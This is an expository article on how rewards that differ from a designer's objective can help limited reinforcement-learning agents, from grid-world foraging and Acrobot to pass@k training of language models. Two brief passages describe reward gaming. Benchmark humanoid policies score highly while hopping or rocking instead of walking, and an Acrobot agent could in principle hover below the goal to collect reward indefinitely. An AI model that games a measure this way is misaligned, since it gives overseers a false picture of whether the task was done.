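# Internal rewards that compensate for an agent's limitations

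## The designer's objective, the agent's reward and the limits of the agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Designers choose what earns reward, and they usually use the same measure by which they will judge the agent. No other reward does better if the agent has unlimited computation and experience, but a different reward can lead a more limited agent to a higher score on the designer's measure.

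In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) placed a simulated learning agent on a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent scored one point for every time step on which it was not hungry, and nothing for drinking. But it could not eat while thirsty, and after each drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step. The researchers tested 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best gave a hungry agent −0.05 when it was thirsty and −0.01 when it was not. Some rewards ignored thirst, and every reward that beat the best of these penalized it. Performance peaked when thirst lowered the reward by 0.04, and some rewards that made drinking more attractive led the agent to drink enough but eat too little.

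Water did not count toward the score. An agent rewarded only for food can in principle learn that drinking makes eating possible, but only by trial and error, and the thirst penalty plausibly speeds up that learning.

### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of such a situation is the Markov decision process. The environment is in one of a set of states, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The return is the reward accumulated over time, as a plain sum, as an average per step, or as a discounted sum

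$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

in which the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a common setting in these experiments, a reward 100 steps away has about 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Many environments are only partially observable, meaning the agent's current observation does not determine which state it is in. Two rooms may look alike, or food may be out of sight. The full history of observations and actions then contains all the information available to the agent. Practical agents store much less than this, and the missing information can reduce the reward they earn.

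An agent can arrive at a policy by planning, which computes good behavior from a model (estimates of where each action leads), or by learning, which changes behavior based on experience. Many agents combine the two. They count how often an action in a given state led to each next state, use those frequencies as a model, and replan with it at every step. The planning depth is the number of future steps such an agent considers before it acts.

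Q-learning, the method in the food-and-water experiment, does without a model. The agent keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r it makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\bigr]$$

where α is the learning rate. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest value; with a small probability ε it acts at random, so as to keep exploring. Given enough experience under suitable conditions, the table converges to the correct values. It can take a long time to do so. Suppose that all entries start at zero, α is 0.1, and the agent finds a reward of 1. The entry for the final action rises to 0.1. On the next pass the entry one step earlier rises to about 0.01, and entries further back are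 still zero. News of a distant reward travels backwards slowly, which is one reason why a nearer reward, such as relief from thirst, can help.

### Evaluation and guidance

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) points out that in the standard setting the same reward both evaluates the agent and guides its planning or learning. A designer can instead use a different function for each purpose. The objective reward expresses what the designer wants, and its accumulated value over the agent's life, the objective return, is the agent's score. The internal reward is the one the agent uses to plan or learn. Sorg gives the example of a chess program whose designer cares only about winning. Wins and losses come at the end of the game, so the designer might also reward the capture of the opponent's queen, which gives the program feedback much earlier.

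Evaluating an agent by a reward assumes that a reward can express what the designer wants. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) consider a designer's preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories. They show that a reward that depends only on the latest transition can represent these preferences exactly when the preferences satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) and a fifth axiom, which governs how adding the same transition to the start of two histories scales the preference between them. Some reasonable-looking goals violate these axioms. For example, a designer who wants as much of one quantity as possible, subject to a minimum expected amount of another, can violate independence. Bowling and colleagues extend the result to the goals of a designer who may observe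 more than the agent does.

Sorg also assumes that the designer knows the objective and can write it down. This separates his problem from the more familiar one of misspecified rewards. In the model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the agent optimizes a proxy because the designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly, and the difference between the proxy and the preferences is a defect. In Sorg's problem, the designer has the right objective and uses it to score the agent's behavior, but deliberately gives the agent a different internal reward.

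### The optimal internal reward

The choice is an optimization problem. Sorg writes its solution as

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,U_{R_O}(h) \;\big|\; h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\bigr]$$

Here G(R) is a particular agent equipped with internal reward R, and M is the environment. Together they produce a history h, which may vary between runs. The function U_{R_O} gives the objective return of that history, calculated from the designer's objective reward R_O. The set 𝓡 contains the candidate internal rewards. The optimal internal reward R\* is the candidate whose agent achieves the highest objective return on average. The amount of internal reward the agent collects does not affect the comparison.

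Let J(R) be the expected objective return of the agent with reward R. By definition, the optimal internal reward R\* maximizes J(R) over the search set. If that set includes the objective reward R_O, then J(R\*) is at least J(R_O), so the agent with the optimal internal reward does no worse than the conventional agent, which uses the objective reward as its internal reward. This holds however the agent plans or learns, even when the agent discounts future rewards and the designer does not.

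The guarantee is also weak. It rules out a loss but does not establish whether there is a gain or how large it might be. It requires an exact search, whereas real searches try a finite number of candidates and estimate J from a finite number of noisy runs, so they can settle on a reward that is slightly worse than the objective one. It also covers only the agent and environment in the formula, and the best reward may change if the planning depth or the layout of the grid does. A designer who expects variety can average over many environments, as Singh and colleagues did. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) states the problem in this form. Its agent lives through several episodes of a task drawn from a distribution, and the reward is chosen to maximize the return over the whole lifetime.

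The definition does not require the new reward to preserve the policy that would be optimal under the old one. Potential-based shaping, a well-known way of adding rewards, does preserve it. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) explains why a designer might give this up. A bounded agent is one whose planning, model, memory, learning method or lifetime keeps it from the best achievable behavior. Since such an agent will not reach the optimal policy anyway, a reward with a different optimum may lead it to a policy that the designer likes better.

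### Six kinds of agent

Identifying what a better reward contributes requires separating its effect from those of other improvements to the agent. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) does this by considering every combination of two choices. The first is whether the internal reward must equal the objective reward or may differ from it. The second is how to set the rest of the design, θ, which includes planning depth and learning rate. θ can be the designer's usual setting, the best setting within a bounded set that the available computing power allows, or the best setting without bounds.

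| | Fixed design | Best design in a bounded set | Best design without bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Objective reward** | A: conventional agent | B: θ-optimal agent | C: θ-unbounded agent |
| **Free reward** | D: F-optimal agent | E: boundedly optimal agent | F: unbounded agent |

(The "F" in agent D's name is the paper's symbol for the return function and does not refer to agent F.) All six agents are compared by their expected objective return. Each step to the right or downwards enlarges the set over which the designer optimizes, and a maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. Hence A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F along one route, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F along another, and B ≤ E between them. B and D have no fixed order, because whether tuning the design or the reward helps more depends on the case. In an experiment with a simulated two-link arm, Sorg and colleagues found that from many starting points, changing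 the reward helped more than making the representation of the arm's state finer or coarser.

C and F should perform equally well. The unbounded set contains every possible mapping from histories to actions, including one that maximizes the expected objective return, and no change of reward can improve on that. (The 2010 paper states this conjecture for E and F, apparently by mistake, since its reasoning fits C and F and Sorg's thesis makes the claim for the corresponding pair.) Changing the reward therefore has less room to improve performance as the bounds on the design loosen. This is consistent with the 2010 experiments, in which a planner deep enough to reach every reward gained nothing from a changed reward.

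Sorg and colleagues focus on the gap between B and C, which is the return lost to the agent's bounds when the designer uses the objective reward. Their central conjecture is that, for many environments and many kinds of bound, E does strictly better than B, so that a freely chosen reward recovers some of the loss. The fraction recovered is (E − B) / (C − B), where each letter stands for that agent's objective return.

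They do not measure B or E, because finding the best design in a rich set is usually intractable. Instead, they use agent A in place of B and an approximation of D in place of E. A may fall short of B, which makes the gain look larger than it is, because ordinary tuning might have produced some of it. D may fall short of E, which makes the gain look smaller, so the net error could have either sign. In his thesis, Sorg drops the fixed-design column and argues that a single design is itself a bounded set with one member, for which A and B coincide. This is correct and enough to show that mitigation occurs, but it does not show how much of the gain would remain if the designer could also adjust the design. The food-and-water experiment is stronger on this point because Singh and colleagues gave every candidate reward its own best learning rate and exploration rate from a coarse grid, and so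 in effect compared B with E for a small set of designs.

The term "boundedly optimal" echoes an older idea. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, objected to perfect rationality as a standard for artificial agents, because choosing the best action takes computation and computation takes time. A chess program that searches to the end of the game will pick the right move and lose on the clock. They proposed to judge programs instead. For a machine M, a bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest expected utility among all the programs that M can run:

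$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where 𝓛 with subscript M is the set of those programs, V is the value to the designer, and **E** is the set of environments. Suppose that a machine has three decision procedures, which need 2, 5 and 7 seconds and deliver decisions of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a deadline at six seconds, the best program runs the five-second procedure and ignores the better one.

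Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the program need not contain a copy of it. Work on internal rewards also lets the agent's objective differ from the designer's, but it considers only programs that try to maximize some reward. An agent of type E running on machine M is one of the programs Russell and Subramanian consider, so it can do no better than the bounded-optimal program for M. Searching over rewards is one practical way to get closer to that program.

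### How the experimenters find a reward

The set of all possible rewards is far too large to search. Sorg and colleagues therefore build each candidate as a weighted sum of a few reward features, which are quantities the agent can compute. In their first experiment, where the designer counts worms eaten, the two features are whether the agent has just eaten and how long ago it last tried the action in question from its current state. Weights of 1 and 0 reproduce the objective reward, so the condition for the guarantee holds. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes none of a planner's choices, so the search can be limited to weight vectors of length one.

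Experimenters score candidate rewards by brute force. They give the agent a candidate reward, run it in a simulated environment, add up the objective reward, and repeat the run to average out chance. Singh and colleagues did this for every reward on their list. Sorg and colleagues sampled weight vectors adaptively, concentrating on promising regions. In their first experiment, they scored candidates over 10,000 steps and then ran the winner again for 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials. The second run matters because luck has probably inflated the top score in a noisy comparison.

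An imperfect search can still support the basic claim, because finding one reward that reliably beats the objective reward proves that such rewards exist. But the comparison favors the free reward in one respect. The search uses many simulated lives in the same environment where the agent will later be scored, and the chosen weights carry some of that experience into the agent. Neither paper adjusts its results for those simulations.

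*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) introduced a second method, Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), which adjusts the reward while the agent is acting. A planner turns reward weights into action choices, so the weights are in effect parameters of the policy. PGRD makes those choices slightly random, with higher-valued actions more probable, and computes how a small change in each weight would alter the probability of the action just taken. When objective reward arrives, PGRD shifts the weights to make the recent actions more likely. Under technical conditions the weights converge, typically to a local optimum, which no small change improves, though a distant set of weights might be better. PGRD therefore lacks the exact guarantee, but it needs no separate search beforehand.

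PGRD applies only to agents that plan by looking ahead, as *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) notes in its survey of the field. The 2018 work on policy gradient methods extended the idea to agents that learn a policy directly. It adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the sum of the objective and added rewards, but adjusts the added reward's parameters to increase the objective reward alone.

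Today large language models often propose the candidate rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, covers 14 such methods. Most of them run in a loop in which the model writes a reward as code, a learner trains on it, a separate measure scores the resulting behavior, and the model revises the code. In one run on a simulated button-pressing task, the best of eight proposed rewards led to 89 percent success and the worst to none, after equal amounts of training. Extra rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the rewards were still weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjusted the coefficients.

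The benchmark also gives reason to doubt that the designer's measure is right. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the available benchmark score, but two raters who had helped create the benchmark judged all nine unnatural. Two raters are few, but hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well, and that result does not depend on the raters' judgment. A search over internal rewards increases whatever the objective return measures, so if that measure accepts a backward hop as walking, a more thorough search will not correct the error.

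## Learners whose lifetime is too short

Q-learning can find the best policy if it has enough time, but the designer may need results sooner. An agent with a lifetime of 10,000 steps can score more with a modest policy it learns in 1,000 steps than with an excellent one that takes 9,000 to learn. The best internal reward therefore depends on the length of the agent's lifetime. Sorg tested this in his thesis with Fish-or-Bait, a simulated world with one easy source of food and one difficult one.

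### Fish or bait

The agent moves on a six-by-six grid with a few internal walls. The top right corner holds an inexhaustible supply of worms and the bottom right corner an inexhaustible supply of fish. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a worm, or eat. In the worm corner it can eat a worm at every step. To eat a fish, it must first pick up a worm, carry it uneaten to the fish corner, and eat there. It can carry only one worm, so it has to go back after each fish. The designer gives 0.04 for each worm eaten and 1.0 for each fish, and adds these up over a fixed number of steps, the horizon. Sorg ran separate experiments for horizons from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, at intervals of 1,000, and reports averages over 200 runs.

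The agent observes its position, whether it is carrying a worm, and its hunger. It is satiated for one step after eating a fish, hungry for one step after eating a worm, and famished otherwise. These observations make up the complete state, so neither memory nor perception limits the agent. It uses Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99, a learning rate of 0.1, and initial estimates of zero, and it takes a random action one step in ten.

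An internal reward in this experiment is a set of three numbers between −1 and 1, one for each hunger level. Sorg tried 39 values for each level, or about 59,000 combinations. The candidates use exactly the same information as the objective reward, which gives 1, 0.04 and 0, and none of them contains information about the route.

More than one objective reward can express the designer's preferences. Adding the same constant c to all three values (1, 0.04 and 0) preserves the ranking of equally long histories, but it can change how a learner behaves. Without a control for this, the free reward's advantage could be due only to a poor choice of those values. Sorg therefore searched at each horizon for the c between −1 and 1 that gave the highest score, and compared the free reward with the objective reward shifted by that c.

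In Q-learning, such a shift amounts to a change in the initial value estimates. An extra c at every step adds

$$C = c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

to the value of every action. Since c + γC = C, the Q-learning update preserves this difference. A learner with shifted rewards and a table of zeros therefore chooses the same actions as a learner with unshifted rewards whose table starts at −C. With γ = 0.99, lowering every reward by 0.01 has the same effect as raising every initial estimate to 1. High initial estimates encourage exploration, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than its estimate, and the untried ones then look better. (Potential-based shaping, for many learners, also amounts to a choice of initial estimates.)

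### When fishing pays

With the best internal reward, the agent lived on worms at horizons up to 25,000 steps and on fish at horizons of 26,000 steps or more. With the best shifted objective reward, it did not switch to fish until the horizon reached 40,000 steps. The internal reward scored higher at every horizon, but its lead was small up to 25,000 steps. The lead then grew sharply and settled at about 450 points beyond 40,000 steps.

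A simple calculation accounts for the switch. Let b and f be the points per step that a practiced agent earns from bait and from fishing, and let t_b and t_f be the number of steps it needs to learn each. Assume that the agent earns nothing while it learns and a constant rate afterwards, and that the learning times do not depend on the horizon T. Fishing then pays if

$$f\,(T - t_f) > b\,(T - t_b), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad T > \frac{f\,t_f - b\,t_b}{f - b}$$

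Sorg reports that the agent takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish under the reward that was best for a horizon of 26,000. If learning to eat bait takes negligible time, a switch from bait to fishing at a horizon between 25,000 and 26,000 steps implies that fishing earns about 1.9 times as much per step as bait. With the same ratio, a switch at 40,000 implies that the agent with the shifted objective reward needs about 19,000 steps to learn to fish, about 7,000 more than with the better reward.

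The size of the lead offers a rough check on these assumptions. If 7,000 extra steps of fishing are worth 450 points, fishing earns between 0.06 and 0.07 points per step and bait earns between 0.03 and 0.04. An agent that ate a worm at every step would earn 0.04 per step, and this one takes a random action one step in ten, so the estimate for bait is plausible.

For lifetimes of up to 12,000 steps, the agent has no time to learn to fish, and the best reward gives a little for a worm and nothing for a fish. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it rewards worms highly and punishes fish heavily, although the designer values a fish at 25 worms. In this range the agent has time to learn to fish, but too little time left afterward to make up for the time spent learning. If fish carried a high reward, the first catches would lead the agent to learn anyway. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward strongly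 favors fish and punishes worms, so the agent does not stay in the worm corner or eat the worm it is supposed to carry.

The reversal shows that an optimal internal reward need not keep the designer's order of preference, but it adds few points. An agent with the shifted objective reward also lives on worms at these horizons and scores almost as much. Some of the small lead may be luck, since the search covered far more free rewards than values of c. Luck is unlikely to explain the 450-point lead at long horizons, where both agents end up fishing but the one with the free reward appears to learn to fish some 7,000 steps sooner.

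The best shifted objective reward for a worm also changes sign, becoming slightly negative from about 40,000 steps on. This requires c to be below −0.04, which corresponds to initial estimates above 4. Eating a worm at every step forever has a discounted value of 0.04 / (1 − 0.99) = 4, so the agent initially estimates that anything it hasn't tried is better than a lifetime of worms. Tuning the initial estimates does eventually get the agent to fish, but with the free reward it does so 14,000 steps earlier.

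Sorg also varied ε, the probability of a random action, and found that the switch to fishing comes later as ε rises. One of the six actions is eating, so an agent acting randomly may eat its worm on the way to the fish. On a walk of ten steps, the agent keeps its worm about 85 percent of the time when ε is 0.1, but only about 42 percent when ε is 0.5. A higher ε therefore makes fishing slower to learn and less rewarding once learned, and both effects raise the break-even horizon.

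This sensitivity also shows that the comparison was incomplete. In the main experiment, Sorg tuned the conventional agent's initial estimates through c but kept both ε and the learning rate at 0.1 for all agents. A designer free to lower ε could probably have made the conventional agent switch earlier as well, which might have reduced the 450-point difference.

Later research on rewards for slow learners has mostly kept the designer's optimum as the goal and tried to help agents reach it faster. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), a teacher who knows the optimal policy designs rewards that speed up learning, and in one version adapts them to the learner's current policy. The work then lets the agent design its own rewards without a teacher. Such a teacher would keep steering a learner toward the fish, even though an agent that lives for only 20,000 steps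 will do better if it never learns to fish.

### Swinging up a two-link arm

Sorg designed Fish-or-Bait himself and could have chosen its numbers to suit the argument, so in their 2010 paper, Sorg and colleagues also used an existing test problem called Acrobot. It simulates a two-link arm that hangs from a fixed joint. The agent can apply torque only at the joint between the links, and an episode ends when it swings the tip one link's length above the fixed joint. The researchers scored each agent by the total number of steps it needed for 50 episodes, including its poor early attempts. Lower scores were better.

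The state consists of two angles and two angular velocities, all continuous, so a table with one entry per state is impossible. The agent instead used coarse coding, which laid 48 grids over the state space, each dividing up a different subset of the four dimensions with k bins per dimension. It estimated a value by adding up one number from each grid. With few bins, the agent applies what it learns in one position to many others, including some where it is wrong. More bins can make the estimates more accurate, but the agent needs more experience to fill them in, and nobody knows the best k in advance.

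The candidate rewards had the form β_E + β_h h, where h is the height of the tip, from −1 when the arm hangs straight down to 1 when it stands upright, with the goal at 0.5. The objective reward is −1 per step, which gives the agent no information until it first reaches the goal. The search found about the same best reward, roughly −0.1 + h, at every resolution. This reward reduced the total number of steps at every resolution except k = 2, where the value estimates were too crude for the agent to use the height.

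Across the resolutions that Sorg and colleagues tried, up to about 12 bins, changing the reward often gained more than changing the number of bins, k. A poor choice of k therefore does not explain the conventional agent's disadvantage, but other settings may still have been badly tuned. The researchers kept the learning rate and the initial estimates fixed, and unlike Sorg in Fish-or-Bait, they did not tune a constant shift.

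The gain also has a different source than in Fish-or-Bait. Height is new information, chosen by people who knew that the tip has to go up. The best reward also departs from the designer's goal in a way that could matter over a longer life. It is positive whenever the tip is above 0.1, and the agent does not discount future rewards, so an agent that learned to keep the tip between 0.1 and 0.5 would collect more reward by never finishing the episode. Evidently, either the learners did not find such a policy in 50 episodes or the arm does not permit one.

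### Training language models on several attempts

The same kind of choice now arises in training language models on problems with checkable answers. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, a 2025 paper with that title, gives the standard form: the model writes a response to a problem, earns 1 if its answer matches the reference answer and 0 if not, and training maximizes the average. If p is the probability that a response to a given problem is correct, this average of p over the problems is the model's pass@1 score. The pass@k score counts a problem as solved if at least one of k independent responses is correct, which happens with probability

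$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If users will see only one response, the designer's objective is pass@1, and pass@k is an internal reward that differs from it. A model that always answered correctly would maximize both, but pass@k gives more weight to improvements on hard problems. If p is the probability that a single response is correct, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. For k = 8, this factor is about 7.5 when p is 0.01, about 0.06 when p is 0.5, and less than a millionth when p is 0.9. Training on pass@8 therefore concentrates on problems that the model hardly ever solves.

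It also gives credit to wrong answers that appear alongside a right one. In the simplest version of the method in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025), if one of 16 responses to a problem is correct and k = 8, the correct response earns 0.5 and each wrong one earns 0.23. This weakens the model's incentive to abandon varied attempts in favor of the answer that has been rewarded so far.

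Walder and Karkhanis trained two models, of 8 and 9 billion parameters, with 16 responses per problem and three runs per setting. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models on the Enigmata puzzles and trained a ByteDance model, Seed1.5-VL-Small, on problems with pictures. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt after each kind of training.

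| Model and test | Trained on pass@1 | Trained on pass@k | Pass@k, then pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, ARC-AGI-1 (easy subset) | 2.0 | 26.7 | |
| Llama3.1-8B, ARC-AGI-1 (easy subset) | 3.3 | 29.7 | |
| Gemma2-9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | |
| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | |
| Gemma2-9B, coding | 37.7 | 35.8 | |
| Llama3.1-8B, coding | 67.4 | 63.6 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Enigmata | 12.9 | 17.9 | 30.8 |
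| Qwen2.5-32B, Enigmata | 45.2 | 44.5 | 46.8 |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small, two picture tests | 63.7 | 63.0 | 64.4 |

The large gains came where training on pass@1 had stalled. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual reasoning puzzles, and even its easy subset was hard for these two models. During training on pass@1, Gemma found a correct answer at least once for only 12 percent of the training puzzles, compared with 84 percent during training on pass@8. Walder and Karkhanis continued each run until 1,000 further steps brought no change in this percentage, so the pass@1 runs had stopped making progress and somewhat longer training would probably not have helped. On mathematics and coding, where pass@1 training worked, training on pass@8 lowered scores by 1.6 to 3.8 points.

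The results of Chen and colleagues support the same conclusion. The smaller Qwen model's score more than doubled when it was trained on pass@k before pass@1, while the larger model's rose by 1.6 points. Much of the difference comes from the cryptographic puzzles. The smaller model solved 1.2 percent of them after pass@1 training alone and 96.9 percent after both stages, whereas the larger one solved 95.8 percent after pass@1 training alone and had little room to improve. The two-stage models received a second round of training, so the extra steps may account for part of the gains.

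Chen and colleagues also tested whether rewarding wrong answers helps by itself. They gave positive rewards to a random 10, 30 or 50 percent of the wrong responses, and performance fell further as the percentage rose. Adding a bonus for randomness in the model's output also did worse than pass@k training, and at its highest setting the bonus could make training collapse. As in Acrobot, tuning matters. A larger k slowed learning at a fixed learning rate, but with a rate four times as high, training on pass@8 became faster than training on pass@4.

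A designer can also change the reward partway through training. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and with k = 1 from then on, and ended with the same pass@1 score as ordinary training and higher scores for every larger k. The designer also has to choose how long the second stage lasts. In one set of runs in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), going from 5 to 20 passes over the training problems raised pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, but lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

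Training on several attempts can also make a model worse at single attempts than it was before. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trained a mathematics model of 1.5 billion parameters on pass@8 for 500 steps, in five runs, and tested it on 500 problems that it had not trained on. Pass@8 rose from 83.8 to 85.5 percent, while pass@1 fell from 70.1 to 67.7 percent. On any one problem, both measures increase with the probability that a single attempt succeeds. But all problems share the model's parameters, so a change that improves performance on one problem can reduce it on another. Pass@8 gives most weight to the hardest problems, and if training on those makes the model worse at the rest, the average success of a single attempt can fall. Barakat and colleagues compared the directions of the two objectives' updates during training and found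 that they had begun to oppose each other by the first check, at step 125, before most of the decline in pass@1.

Pass@k also does not help when the model never succeeds. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, selected problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. With a larger k, fewer of these problems became solvable and the average reward fell. If every response is wrong, all of them earn zero under either objective, so the model learns nothing. When a correct response does appear, pass@k gives it a smaller advantage over the wrong ones, which slows learning where successes are rare. The ARC models of Walder and Karkhanis had occasional successes to learn from. Qu and colleagues made progress by showing the model the opening of a human solution during training, which raised its chance of earning the reward without changing the reward itself.

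## A planner that looks only a few steps ahead

An agent that knows its world perfectly can still act at random if every reward is more steps away than it plans ahead. Sorg and colleagues studied this limitation in the first experiment of their 2010 paper on boundedness. They scored the agent only on its long-run rate of success, so slow learning hardly mattered, though it had held back the agents in Fish-or-Bait.

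### Three corridors and a worm

The world is a three-by-three grid. Walls separate the rows everywhere except in the left column, so each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right. A worm lies at one of the three dead ends. The agent can move in four directions or eat, and a move into a wall has no effect. After the agent eats the worm, it is satiated for one step, and a new worm appears at random at one of the other two dead ends. The designer scores each step 1 if the agent is satiated and 0 otherwise, and averages the scores over an unlimited lifetime. The agent always sees its own location, its hunger and the worm.

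The next worm is always five or six moves away. Eating takes one more step, so a perfect agent needs 6.3 steps per worm on average, or about 0.158 worms per step.

From its learned model, in which T̂(s′|s, a) is the estimated probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, the agent computes the value of each action over the next d steps:

$$Q_d(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s'|s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{d-1}(s',a')\bigr], \qquad Q_0(s,a) = 0$$

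An action's value over one step is its expected immediate reward. Its value over two steps is that reward plus the best one-step value available afterwards, and so on up to the planning depth, d. The agent takes the action with the highest value and chooses at random among ties.

If the worm is m moves away, the plan must cover those moves, the act of eating, and one more step, because the reward arrives while the agent is satiated. The required depth is therefore m + 2, which is at most 8. With a shorter plan, a hungry agent finds no reward on any path, so all five values are zero and it moves at random, even though it sees the worm and its model contains the route.

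We can calculate from the layout how much this slows a conventional agent once it has learned its model. An agent that picks among five actions at random takes an average of five steps to leave a dead end and, in general, 5n steps to get through a passage with n cells behind it. Adding up these times until the worm comes within range gives the following rates.

| Planning depth | Steps per worm | Worms per step |
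|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 165 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 121 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 82 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 24 | 0.042 |
| 6 | 13.3 | 0.075 |
| 7 | 7.7 | 0.130 |
| 8 or more | 6.3 | 0.158 |

The first row agrees with the 0.0060 worms per step that Sorg and colleagues measured for a random agent in these corridors. At depth 4, the agent spends 45 of the 48 steps wandering and the other 3 walking to the worm and eating it.

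### A reward for actions not taken lately

Sorg and colleagues left the planner as it was and changed its reward to a weighted sum of the reward for eating and a recency bonus,

$$\phi_c(s,a) = 1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s. An action that it took there one step ago earns 0, one from two steps ago earns 0.5, and one from ten steps ago earns 0.9. The bonus never exceeds 1. Sutton had used a similar reward in 1990, as Sorg recounts, for an agent whose world changed although its model assumed that it did not. The bonus led that agent to recheck actions it had not tried for a while.

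Suppose the worm is out of range and that at step 100 the agent stands in the left cell of the middle corridor. It last went up from there at step 60, down at step 70 and right at step 90. It walked into the left wall at step 98 and tried to eat at step 99. The bonuses for these five actions are 0.975, 0.967, 0.9, 0.5 and 0. A planner of depth 1 compares only these numbers, so it goes up, the action with the highest bonus. It goes down on its next visit to this cell and right on the visit after that. In ten visits it takes each exit twice, whereas an agent that chooses at random has an 11 percent chance of never going up.

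A walk that takes the exits from each place in rotation is called a rotor-router walk. *The Cover Time of Deterministic Random Walks* (Friedrich, 2010) studies how long such a walk takes to reach every place in a network. Depending on the layout, it can be faster than a random walk, slower, or about as fast, so rotation alone doesn't guarantee a gain. In the corridors it also wastes turns, because the rotation includes walking into walls and eating where there is no worm.

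Deeper planning makes better use of the bonus. A planner of depth 3 adds up the bonuses along three steps, so it can leave a corridor where it has just tried everything and head for one it has not entered for a long time. The sums are approximate because the agent does not update c while it plans. If it last walked into a certain wall 30 steps ago, a plan to do so three times in a row appears to earn about 0.97 each time, although the second attempt would earn nothing. The agent corrects this error after the first attempt, when it plans again with the new value of c.

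### The gain at each depth

Sorg and colleagues searched for the best pair of weights separately at each depth from 0 to 9. The changed reward made no difference at depth 0, and it could not help from depth 8 on because behavior was already optimal. It helped greatly at depths 1 to 7. At some of these depths, the agent with the recency bonus did at least as well as a conventional agent that planned two steps further.

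By the calculation above, increasing a conventional agent's planning depth from 4 to 6 raises its intake from 0.021 to 0.075 worms per step, and increasing it from 5 to 7 raises its intake from 0.042 to 0.130. The gains that Sorg plots by depth are all below 0.07, so the bonus cannot have replaced two steps of planning at depth 5 or 6, where two more steps add over 0.08.

Sorg and colleagues expect other limitations to show the same pattern, with the largest gain at some intermediate level. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because the set-up guarantees no gain at either extreme. A planner of depth 0 ignores its reward, and a planner of depth 8 has no room to improve, so any gain at the depths in between would produce a peak there. The experiment is informative mainly because the gain was large.

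How much computation the bonus saves depends on how the agent plans. In this world nearly every action has one outcome, so a full search tree of depth d contains about 5^d paths. Searching two steps deeper multiplies that number by 25, for example from 625 paths at depth 4 to 15,625 at depth 6. If every action could lead to any of |S| states, the factor would be (5|S|)².

Dynamic programming takes much less computation when there are few states. It computes the one-step values for all states, then uses them to compute the two-step values, and so on, with one sweep through the states for each step of depth. Only 33 combinations of location, worm and hunger can occur in the corridors, so a sweep updates 165 values. Going from depth 4 to depth 6 takes six sweeps instead of four, which is 50% more computation. A designer who planned this way would use depth 8. The experiment is therefore a small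 model of worlds with too many states to sweep.

The recency bonus might not work as well in large worlds, where an agent seldom meets the same state twice. The agent has hardly ever tried any of the actions available in its current state, so each one earns about the same bonus and the agent is back to choosing at random. Sorg and colleagues did not test the bonus in a large world.

### Why the bonus must not fade

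Researchers usually add exploration bonuses to help an agent learn, and design them to disappear once it has learned. Some methods reward visits to a state only until the agent has seen it often enough to model it well. Others give an action that the agent has tried n times a bonus such as 1/(n + 1), which falls below a thousandth after a thousand tries.

In the corridors, the agent needs an orderly way to search for worms throughout its life. It soon has a correct model and learns nothing more from another trip down an empty corridor, but after every meal the next worm is again five or six moves away, so a planner of depth 4 has no grounds for choosing a direction. The recency bonus keeps the search orderly because it depends on how long ago the agent took an action, not on how often it has done so.

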